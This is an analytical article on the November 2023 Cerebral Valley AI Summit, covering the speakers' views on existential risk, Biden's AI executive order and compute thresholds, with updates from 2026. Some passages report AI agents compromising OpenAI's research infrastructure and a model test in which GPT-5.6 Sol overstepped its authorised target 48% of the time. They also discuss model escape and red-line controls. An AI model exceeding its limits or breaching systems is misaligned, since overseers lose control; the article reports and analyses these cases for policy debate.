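# The Cerebral Valley AI Summit of November 2023

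## The organisers, the programme and the surviving records

The second Cerebral Valley AI Summit was a one-day, invitation-only conference for people who start or finance artificial intelligence companies. It took place on Wednesday 15 November 2023 at the SFJAZZ Center, a concert hall in the Hayes Valley neighbourhood of San Francisco. The hosts were Eric Newcomer, an independent journalist whose newsletter, *Newcomer*, covers startups and venture capital, and Max Child and James Wilsterman, the co-founders of Volley, which makes voice-controlled AI games. More than 300 founders, investors and technology executives attended. Two days later the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The talks therefore show what well-connected people in the industry were saying just before the crisis at its best-known company.

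Much of what the speakers said was shop talk about valuations, corporate software and self-driving cars. The disagreements still worth attention were about existential risk (the risk that humanity perishes or permanently loses control of its future), the regulation of AI (including whether developers should keep releasing open-source models), and how much confidence OpenAI deserved. The speakers called a model "open-source" if anyone could download its trained parameters, or weights. "Open-weight" is more exact, since a developer can publish the weights and still keep the training data and code private.

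A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others adapt to many uses. GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, was the usual example. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, this gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. Regulators like the measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

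### The first edition and the MosaicML deal

In January 2023 Amber Yang, an investor at the venture firm Bloomberg Beta, posted that people were calling Hayes Valley "Cerebral Valley" because of its AI communities and hacker houses, the shared homes where programmers live and work. Fortune (2023) reported that Yang later implied the post was partly a joke, but the nickname stuck.

The conference also started casually. According to Newcomer (2023), in *Cerebral Valley AI Summit 2*, he was flying to California for his bachelor party, and two of the guests, Child and Wilsterman, suggested a small event at Volley's office so that he could call the weekend a business trip. By 30 March 2023 it had grown into an all-day conference for 200 people at $599 a ticket. This was a big step for a two-year-old newsletter that, according to Newcomer's *Introducing the Cerebral Valley AI Summit*, consisted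 of its author and a chief of staff. The office was so cramped that he spent part of the day shushing rich people who were trying to do deals during the talks.

Speakers had already made some of November's arguments on stage in March. In Newcomer's *What We Learned at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit*, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, argues for transparency. Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generator company Stability AI, explains why he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data-analytics company Databricks, answers that it is too late to pause. Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora and sat on OpenAI's board, also spoke.

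Ghodsi met Naveen Rao that day. Rao ran MosaicML, a startup whose software let companies train models on their own data. Their first real conversation was at a dinner after the conference, at the restaurant Rich Table, according to *The inside story of how one of the biggest A.I. deals* (Beltran, 2023). Ghodsi asked Rao for a video call in May and signed a term sheet, the outline of an offer, on 29 May. The companies announced the purchase on 26 June and closed it in July. Databricks (2023) put the price at about $1.3 billion, including retention packages to encourage staff to stay. MosaicML had 62 employees, so the price was about $21 million per employee.

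On stage in November, Ghodsi and Rao told a shorter version, recorded in Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak* (2023). Ghodsi said he had looked over an employee's shoulder, seen MosaicML's website on the screen, and phoned his head of acquisitions, who told him to call Rao that weekend. Business Insider's *Eric Newcomer is bringing his Cerebral Valley AI Summit to New York* (2024) shortened the story further, describing the deal as "negotiated over dinner at the summit". Beltran's dates rule this out, because the dinner introduced buyer to seller and the merger talks began a month or more later.

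Newcomer pointed out that he took no fee for the deal, but it was excellent publicity for his event. He quoted Insider's description of the summit, "the AI conference that spawned a $1.3 billion deal", in *Announcing 3 New Cerebral Valley Speakers*, and he booked Ghodsi and Rao to open the second edition.

### Tickets, sponsors and timing

Newcomer's *Announcing Cerebral Valley 2* listed the price as $1,599, or $299 for founders. Guests had to apply, and paying newsletter subscribers got some preference. HP and Oracle were the top sponsors. Newcomer had invited companies to sponsor "the event and our coverage of it". Advertisements for Oracle's and Nvidia's computing services appear in his written recap and at the start of the podcast recordings.

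Newcomer held the second edition less than eight months after the first because, he wrote, AI was moving too fast to wait a year. The weeks before it were busy. On 16 October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay against attempts to hold technology back. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. On 1 and 2 November the British government gathered ministers, researchers and company heads at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. OpenAI held its first developer day on 6 November, and in Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (2023) the host asks a guest whether OpenAI was about to "destroy every startup". On the day of the summit, Biden met Xi Jinping, China's president, south of San Francisco. Leaders from around the Pacific were in the city that week for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation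 (APEC) meetings.

### The programme

The Cerebral Valley AI Summit published a schedule of fifteen sessions after the welcome, most of them interviews of about twenty minutes.

| Time | On stage | Interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Ali Ghodsi (Databricks) and Naveen Rao (MosaicML) | Eric Newcomer |
| 10:25 | Meng Ru Kuok (BandLab, music software), the composer Ed Newton-Rex, Alex Pall (the Chainsmokers; Mantis VC) and the songwriter Emily Warren | Ellen Huet |
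| 10:50 | Raquel Urtasun (Waabi, self-driving vehicles) | solo talk |
| 11:00 | Clara Shih (Salesforce AI, business software) | Eric Newcomer |
| 11:20 | Chase Lochmiller (Crusoe Energy, power for computing) | Eric Newcomer |
| 11:40 | Kanjun Qiu (Imbue, AI agents) and Jason Warner (Poolside, AI for programming) | Alex Konrad |
| 1:30 | Reid Hoffman (co-founder of LinkedIn; partner at the venture firm Greylock) | Eric Newcomer |
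| 1:55 | Dmitri Dolgov (Waymo, robotaxis) | James Wilsterman |
| 2:15 | Chris Lattner (Modular AI, software for running models) | Max Child |
| 2:35 | Holden Karnofsky (director of AI strategy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy) | Casey Newton |
| 3:30 | Sri Viswanath (Coatue, an investment firm) | solo talk |
| 3:40 | Nedim Fresko (Amazon, Alexa devices) | James Wilsterman |
| 4:00 | May Habib (Writer, text generation for companies) and Alex Ratner (Snorkel AI, training data) | Max Child |
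| 4:20 | Vinod Khosla (Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI) | Eric Newcomer |
| 4:40 | Mustafa Suleyman (co-founder of DeepMind; head of the chatbot company Inflection) | Eric Newcomer |

Newcomer conducted six of the thirteen interviews himself. His co-hosts conducted two each, and three reporters he knew (Huet, Konrad and Newton) did the rest.

Several sessions had little to do with risk or regulation. Lochmiller talked about electricity. Lattner, who had worked at Apple and Tesla, predicted that Apple would fix its voice assistant Siri in 2024 and doubted that Tesla would catch up with Waymo by 2025. Wilsterman pressed Dolgov on Waymo's reaction to the troubles of its rival Cruise, which had stopped running robotaxis in San Francisco after one was in an accident involving a pedestrian.

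Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023), a series of posts that pairs the video of each session with a short summary, includes the music panel. The panellists agreed that cheap recording tools had already caused a glut of mediocre songs and that AI would probably make it worse. Newton-Rex then revealed that he had recently left Stability AI, where he ran the audio team. His team's music generator used licensed recordings and shared revenue with the rights-holders, but he objected to the company's wider position that training on copyrighted work without permission counts as fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without consent.

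Silicon Republic reported that Newton-Rex announced his resignation in a long post on X on 15 November, the day of the summit. He also made his case in *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, in the trade publication Music Business Worldwide. His panel was due to start at 10:25 a.m. It is unclear whether he posted before or after the panel, so the people in the hall may have heard the news first.

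### The records

Newcomer filmed the day, and by early December every talk was on YouTube, according to Newcomer's *Watch the Full Cerebral Valley AI Summit*. The Hoffman, Khosla and Ghodsi–Rao sessions also have podcast transcripts, but software generated these and they contain errors in names. The host appears as "Eric Nucumber" and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz as "And Richard Horowitz". The "Matt Stegmar" whom Khosla dismisses is almost certainly Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk.

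The transcripts also lack speaker labels. It is easy to tell who is talking when Newcomer is questioning one person, but harder in the session with Ghodsi and Rao, who often finished each other's thoughts. For example, one of them calls GPT-4 "still the king". This was probably Ghodsi, because the speaker then explains what "he" had been saying about business customers, and the previous answer sounds like Rao's.

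Newcomer's written summaries name the speakers, which settles some of these cases, but a quotation that appears only in a summary may be a tidied version of what the person said. Newcomer's summary of the Ghodsi–Rao session, for example, says the head of acquisitions told Ghodsi that if he wanted to buy MosaicML he had to "do it this weekend". The transcript has "call him this weekend", which refers to a phone call rather than a purchase and fits Beltran's timeline much better.

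This matters most for Suleyman and Karnofsky, whose sessions Newcomer posted as videos with summaries but no transcripts. Each video runs about twenty minutes, the length of the scheduled slots, so both are probably complete. Newcomer quoted Suleyman at some length. Karnofsky, whom Newcomer considered the strongest voice for caution, has the thinnest written record of any guest. Newcomer wrote only two sentences about him and used the same two in his recap of the whole summit, so they count as one piece of testimony.

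Newcomer's recap, the earliest of these accounts, is dated 17 November, the day Altman was fired. Its detailed panel summaries were for paying subscribers only. The free part mentions that Altman dropped in on the speakers' dinner, without any hint that he was about to be fired. Newcomer posted the videos, the podcasts and their summaries after the firing, when he and his readers had a new reason to care about what people had said about OpenAI.

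Newcomer's recap, posted on 17 November, says he was on stage "yesterday", which would put the summit on the 16th. All the other evidence supports the 15th. The organisers warned ticket-holders about APEC street closures on that date, Newcomer gives it in the introductions to both podcasts, and he told Hoffman on stage that Biden was meeting Xi "today". He probably drafted the recap on the 16th and didn't change the word before posting it.

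Newcomer was the summit's organiser, interviewer and main chronicler, and he had sold sponsorship for both the event and its coverage. That is a reason to treat his judgements, such as his report that Khosla was "a pretty unanimous crowd favorite", as an organiser's view of his own event, though not a reason to distrust the recordings. Outside coverage offers little to check those judgements against. Business Insider ran its own photograph of Ghodsi and Rao on stage, but the accompanying article, from April 2024, mostly relays Newcomer's plans for a New York edition.

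Newcomer's summaries also leave things out, so a topic's absence from one is weak evidence that nobody raised it. The recap includes Wilsterman's question about Cruise, surely the most awkward one Dolgov faced, but Newcomer's summary of that session covers ride counts, new cities and a roomier vehicle without mentioning Cruise.

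## What speakers said about existential risk

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. By November there was a backlash. Newcomer asked Ghodsi and Rao whether existential risk was "just a way to hype up the industry", and later told Hoffman that some people saw the subject as a promotional technique.

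Karnofsky wanted a rule that would make companies stop. Hoffman, Ghodsi, Rao and Khosla were fairly calm about the risk, but for different reasons. Suleyman's view was somewhere between theirs and Karnofsky's.

### Hoffman's portfolio

Hoffman told Newcomer that the people who warn of existential risk are "serious and earnest", but he had not signed the statement. He said that pandemics and climate change are just bad, whereas AI might add some "robot risk" but could also help to stop pandemics, improve the climate and deal with asteroids. He thought the people giving the warnings were wrong to treat each risk "solo" instead of looking at humanity's whole portfolio of risks, which he thought AI improved.

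Some algebra makes the claim easier to test. Let R be the chance that something other than AI ruins humanity's future this century, f the fraction of that risk that AI removes, and a the risk that AI adds. AI then helps if a is smaller than f × R. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose the other risks total 5% and AI cuts them by a fifth, to 4%. AI is then worth having, on this measure, only if it adds less than 1 percentage point of its own. (If the risks are independent the limit is 1.04 points, because humanity can only perish once.)

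Even if AI eliminated every other danger, it could offset at most 5 percentage points of new risk. Newcomer had told Ghodsi and Rao that morning that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw about a 20% chance of "something like really bad". Anyone who took that to mean extinction could accept Hoffman's method and still reject his conclusion. The disagreement is almost entirely about the size of a, for which Hoffman gave no figure.

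Hoffman also compares AI with no AI, but developers are usually choosing how carefully to build it. Suppose hasty development adds 0.8 points of risk and careful development adds 0.3. Both pass Hoffman's test, with totals of 4.8% and 4.3%, but the careful version is better. The other risks continue while developers wait. If those risks are spread evenly over the century, each year without AI's help adds only 0.01 points, so a five-year delay would add 0.05 points of risk and avoid 0.5. Hoffman didn't make this argument here, but he could fairly answer that less careful rivals wouldn't wait, in which case the delay might avoid much less risk.

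The portfolio view also doesn't explain why Hoffman withheld his signature. The statement called for making the reduction of AI's extinction risk a priority, not for giving up AI, and someone managing a portfolio of risks should want to reduce every one. Hoffman seemed to accept this in practice. He said that all his AI projects had safety teams, and that it was "dumb" to think a major technology could have no bad side effects.

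### The price of a GPT-4

Ghodsi and Rao both rejected the 20% figure. In Newcomer's transcript, one of them called it "completely random" and the other said it was "way, way overcalling it". They agreed that AI would one day match or exceed human intelligence but differed on how worrying that was. The one who rated the risk a little higher then offered to argue his colleague's side.

He said GPT-4 took a lot of money and time to train. The scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, imply that a better model will take even more. Models therefore can't reproduce themselves. If producing a GPT-4 took one cent and one second, somebody could run a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly generates many variants and keeps the best ones. The models might then improve without people. He thought we are safe until that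 happens.

Newcomer's summary credits this argument to Rao, but Ghodsi probably voiced it, because the other man in the exchange then talks about robot safety, which Newcomer also credits to Rao. Ghodsi was most likely stating Rao's view for him. Rao then endorsed it, saying that the risk would become relevant "when it becomes one cent".

The scaling laws describe what the next, better model will cost with a given method. The cost of matching an existing model falls as chips, data and methods improve, and one of the two men had said a few minutes earlier that a model stays relevant for six months to a year at most. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. Training an equivalent model for one cent would require a ten-billion-fold reduction, which would take ten years if the cost fell tenfold a year and about 21 years if it fell threefold a year. The protection is therefore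 real but temporary, and neither man claimed more than that. Rao said he didn't know what would happen in 20 years.

A bigger difficulty is that a model can reproduce without training a new one. A trained model is a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Rao came close to this point when he said that computer viruses already replicate and escape, and asked whether people were "slapping AI on" an old problem. But an ordinary virus can't devise a new attack when someone blocks the old one.

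Rao called talk of models escaping "rhetoric". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company discovered that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had compromised its research infrastructure. This was a security failure, though far from a threat to humanity, at a time when training a leading model was still very expensive.

The one-cent threshold is too strict. A company will pay for the loop once the improvements are worth more than they cost, and Khosla expected that to happen soon.

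### Khosla's asteroid

Khosla was the most dismissive speaker of the day. He told Newcomer that the chance of "a sentient AI going wild" in the next 10 or 15 years was about the same as the chance of an asteroid hitting Earth in "the next whatever years", and he blamed the worry on academics with nothing better to do. He took biological and cyber risks seriously, and had spent the morning discussing biological risks at an AI security meeting, but he thought falling behind China was a larger danger. *Billionaire tech investor Vinod Khosla says he's more worried about China* (Gordon and Murray, 2023) reports that he held the same view at a Fortune conference a month later.

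Khosla's asteroid comparison is hard to interpret because the risk depends on the asteroid's size. Small asteroids reach the atmosphere all the time and burn up. One a kilometre across, big enough to do worldwide damage, arrives roughly once in half a million years, so the chance over 15 years is about 1 in 33,000. If Khosla meant a risk about that small, his forecast was extremely confident, and he gave no reasons for it. Later in the same interview he complained that people dwell on "this 10% probability of something bad happening" and ignore the benefits. That probability is thousands of times larger than 1 in 33,000, though he may have been repeating somebody else's number or thinking of biological and cyber attacks.

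The word "sentient" is also unhelpful, because a model doesn't need feelings to do damage. It only has to pursue a task beyond the limits people set. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, describes a test of whether a model oversteps such limits when given a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These results are evidence that the problem exists and that developers can make progress on it.

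Near the end of the interview, Newcomer asked how much further models could improve. Khosla said that nobody was anywhere near the limits, that GPT-5 would probably help design GPT-6, and that "you got this exponential effect". He was warning startups that self-improving AI might put them out of business. About eight minutes earlier, he had called the fear of runaway AI nonsensical.

The two views can go together. If people's ability to control AI improves as fast as AI does, then a model that helps to build its successor is simply a productive tool. But everything hangs on that "if", and Khosla didn't argue for it. OpenAI, the company he had backed, was less sure by September 2026: "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", it wrote. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

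### Did GPT-5 help design GPT-6?

During 2026, OpenAI's staff came to rely on coding agents for much of their daily work. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and that its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

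OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November 2026. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The median researcher's daily usage had reached $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that the heaviest users ran up $23,000 a day, and that agents that monitored training runs well failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

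It is easy to read too much into these numbers. OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated over the same months, so part of the rise may come from choosing tasks better. Agents can also run all day and produce nothing useful, and some staff OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

Those interviews are the best evidence in The Rundown AI's account for judging Khosla's forecast. The researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Khosla was right that AI would help, but with GPT-6 it helped mostly with the labour. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

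Khosla's "exponential effect" is harder to establish, because more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure progress itself at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

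The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly. Well-defined tasks are also the ones where AI does best.

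Even so, this is a problem for the argument from cost. As Ghodsi and Rao expected, training remained expensive and no model was producing successors by itself. But AI sped up the development of better AI while OpenAI paid for the computing and its staff chose the goals. The remaining safeguard was mostly the staff, who OpenAI said still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also said that computing power might become a more important limit as other bottlenecks eased.

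### Suleyman's distant AGI

Suleyman closed the day by telling Newcomer that "it's rational to be concerned about risks and downsides". He said people had been asking him about AGI for 15 years. He found the term difficult to pin down and thought AGI was "a lot further out than a lot of people might think".

Newcomer judged Suleyman more worried than Hoffman, his co-founder at Inflection, and pointed to Suleyman's 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, which criticises clever people's "pessimism aversion". Hoffman had claimed on stage that they agreed about which risks mattered, namely what people, especially malicious ones, do with AI and how it affects jobs. Those dangers don't depend on AGI, so Suleyman could consistently be concerned about AI and think AGI was far away.

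His remark is almost impossible to judge as a forecast, because he gave no date and "a lot of people" could mean anyone. His own work has since moved towards AGI. By November 2025 he was running Microsoft's AI division and discussing how close AI was to human level on most knowledge tasks, in an interview in The Singju Post's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025). He unveiled a "superintelligence team" that month, according to Bloomberg (2025). Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human ability, so it would be odd to start building it if AGI were still remote.

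His point about definitions has held up better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but the company's own researchers were complaining about their agents' judgement at the time. Whether that counts as nearly AGI depends on which ability one considers most important, and the answer may not matter at all for the risks that concerned Suleyman and Hoffman.

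### Karnofsky's red lines

In his interview with the technology journalist Casey Newton, Karnofsky called for strong red lines that would force a company to halt work on AI if its foundation models outgrew its ability to contain them, according to Newcomer's summary. Newcomer didn't record whether Karnofsky wanted laws or the companies' own policies to force the halt.

The rule works in roughly the same way in either case. Before training, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and decides what protection a model with that ability would need. It tests for the ability at intervals. If a model has it and the protection isn't ready, work stops until it is. Since a model may improve a lot between tests, the company also needs an early-warning threshold, set low enough that a model below it at one test can't pass the dangerous level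 before the next.

The rule is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to agree about the probability of disaster. If Khosla was right, he could accept it without giving anything up, because no model would ever trigger it. People who think the danger is close would get a halt when the evidence appeared. The hard parts are choosing the tests and making a company obey the result when stopping would cost it billions.

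Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and had once sat on OpenAI's board. Two months before the summit, Anthropic had adopted a policy much like this one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause if safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky therefore had a family interest in the idea, though the rule would have bound Anthropic as well.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and gave up its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and Karnofsky defended the change. The reasoning was that if a careful company stops alone, the less careful ones carry on and set the pace. This is a serious argument, but without that promise, a red line is no more binding than a good intention. By September Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast,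 Mostly Redacted*). That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Anthropic's experience also shows how hard it is to tell when a model has reached a red line. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that a private version of the same report called it "plausible" that the company had passed that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. If a red line lay at exactly two, nobody could say with confidence whether the company had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already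 crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Companies can pause work, at least briefly. After the July break-in, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, and restricted work on the model to more secure systems. This is fairly close to what Karnofsky asked for in 2023, except that OpenAI itself decided whether to apply the rule to its own work.

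In the week after the second restriction, the computing power going to Astra-type models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed. Restricting one model can contain it while the company's research continues at nearly full speed, so anyone who wants a halt to allow more time for safety work would also have to decide what happens to the idle chips.

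## What speakers said about regulation and open-source models

President Biden had issued his executive order on AI sixteen days before the summit. It mostly required developers to report information, and it did not prohibit anyone from training or publishing a powerful model.

### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were building, or intended to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were very good at dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to be. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

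A company had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and how the model did in red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking, influencing events and self-replication, but this part of the order didn't require them to run any.

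Biden made the reports compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

The order also set provisional computing thresholds for reporting. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The general threshold is about 300 times the training compute of GPT-3 and, by outside estimates, about five times that of GPT-4, so probably no existing model exceeded it. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

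The order let companies train models with any amount of compute as long as they reported runs above 10^26 operations, though Ghodsi and Rao both spoke of its "limits".

### Hoffman and Khosla on the order

Newcomer wrote that almost all the panellists endorsed the order. That may be true, but the transcripts cover only four of the 21 guests, and of those only Hoffman was enthusiastic.

Hoffman had met Biden at the Fairmont hotel the day before. He called himself a "95, 98% supporter" of the order and praised its reporting duties, its third-party testing and the choice of the Commerce Department to lead. He also liked that the White House had first got voluntary commitments from companies and then made some duties compulsory. In Masters of Scale's *Inside Reid Hoffman's meeting with President Biden*, he explains that voluntary commitments show officials what companies think they can do, and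 that officials can then ask universities and others what is missing. A month after the summit, he called the order a "very good start" (Sternlicht, 2023, *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to 'fumble the future'*).

Hoffman opposed the part of the order on competition. The order promised to address "risks from dominant firms' use of key assets" such as chips, computing power and data, and it encouraged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition regulator then led by Lina Khan, to consider using its existing powers. According to the transcript Newcomer published, Hoffman answered that a company isn't bad just because it is big, that big companies extend American influence, and that "startups are not being impeded right now". He gave Inflection, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

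These examples are awkward because all three companies had raised large sums from technology giants, Inflection and OpenAI from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. They show that a well-connected startup could get the computing power it needed, but with help from the companies a regulator would want to examine. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, had co-founded Inflection and had a stake in OpenAI, so antitrust scrutiny could have hurt his interests in several ways. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, which left one fewer independent competitor, though it doesn't prove that Microsoft had held Inflection back.

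Khosla agreed with Hoffman about the FTC and was much ruder about Khan. He thought the order was "okay". He had spent a lot of time in Washington arguing that regulation shouldn't slow the United States in its contest with China, and he was glad that much of the order took account of this. When Newcomer asked whether worse regulation was coming, Khosla said it was too early to tell, because the next year would be about getting elected and "the next four years will be the important years".

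He was right about that. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). Hoffman's praise for the order's gradual method did not account for how easily a later president could cancel it. Undoing an act of Congress would have required another act.

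### Rao and the number 10^26

In Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak at Cerebral Valley* (2023), a speaker who is probably Rao thought NIST was a natural home for AI oversight. He approved of the order's focus on transparency and on tools for tracing where data comes from. Databricks sells data tools, and he added that there were "opportunities here in terms of market".

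He disliked the compute threshold. He said that what counted as a big model changed every year, and that nobody had specified the numerical precision at which to count operations. He also wondered whether officials would need a year and a committee to change the threshold. He thought it was high enough for the next year or two but would probably look silly in five years.

Precision matters less for training than it seems, because a training run takes about the same number of operations with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the order counted all operations alike. It matters more for clusters, because a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. By Nvidia's specifications, a cluster would need about 100,000 H100 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, but about 50,000 at 8 bits.

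Rao had more reason to worry about slow officials. The Commerce Department was allowed to change the threshold whenever it needed to, but the detailed reporting rules it proposed in September 2024 kept it at 10^26, and the department hadn't finished those rules when Trump revoked the order.

California still used the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training. These models are far more capable than GPT-4, yet most took less than about five times its training compute.

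The threshold looked badly out of date after three years, not five. Rao seems to have expected it to become too low as large models became ordinary, so that it would catch models nobody needs to worry about. At Anthropic it had instead become too high, because better methods got more ability out of each operation.

The two problems need opposite remedies. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a threshold meant to catch that ability should fall to 10^26 / g^t after t years. If g is 3, the threshold should be about 4 × 10^24 after three years. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which corresponds to a g of about 2.2. A regulator who only wanted to hear about the biggest training runs of the day might still need to raise the threshold.

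IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. He wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as compute. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

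That belief is also a reason for caution, since other companies' models may need more compute, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded 10^26. The post itself raises a more serious problem with some proposals for international agreements, which would monitor only the largest computing clusters on the assumption that nobody could train a dangerous model on a smaller one. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, that assumption may soon be false, or may be false already.

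### Pledges and a manifesto

Hoffman told Newcomer that self-regulation was generally good because an industry usually has a sound idea of what a rule will cost. That is true of the industry's own costs, but companies have less reason to be careful about costs to other people.

He had nevertheless declined to sign a responsible-AI pledge for investors that Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst was promoting. He agreed that investors had responsibilities too, but said Greylock didn't impose things on founders and that presenting them with a ten-item list seemed "a little dictatorial". Greylock preferred to choose founders with good ethics. It didn't make companies promise to have a culture free of sexual harassment either, he said, but it wanted nothing to do with a founder who would tolerate it.

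This is consistent with his support for the White House commitments, because those were promises companies made about their own conduct. But as a safeguard, it relies heavily on one judgement made before the investment. Founders leave, and even good ones behave differently when a rival is about to overtake them. Investors could also have promised to ask about safety before investing, without dictating anything to anyone.

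By late 2026 the leading companies were discussing a more ambitious kind of self-regulation. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had suggested that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A company would promise not to pass a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. In response, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in this one. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a company could stay within its limit and still make its model much more capable. The 10^26 figure has a similar problem, because a single number is easy to check but can leave out most of the progress.

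Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" argued that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. It also listed "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas it opposed. Hoffman told Newcomer that he too was a techno-optimist, and was amused that Andreessen had borrowed from his writing without credit. But he wanted people to be "intentional" about what they built, such as by stopping AI from making it easier to build bombs.

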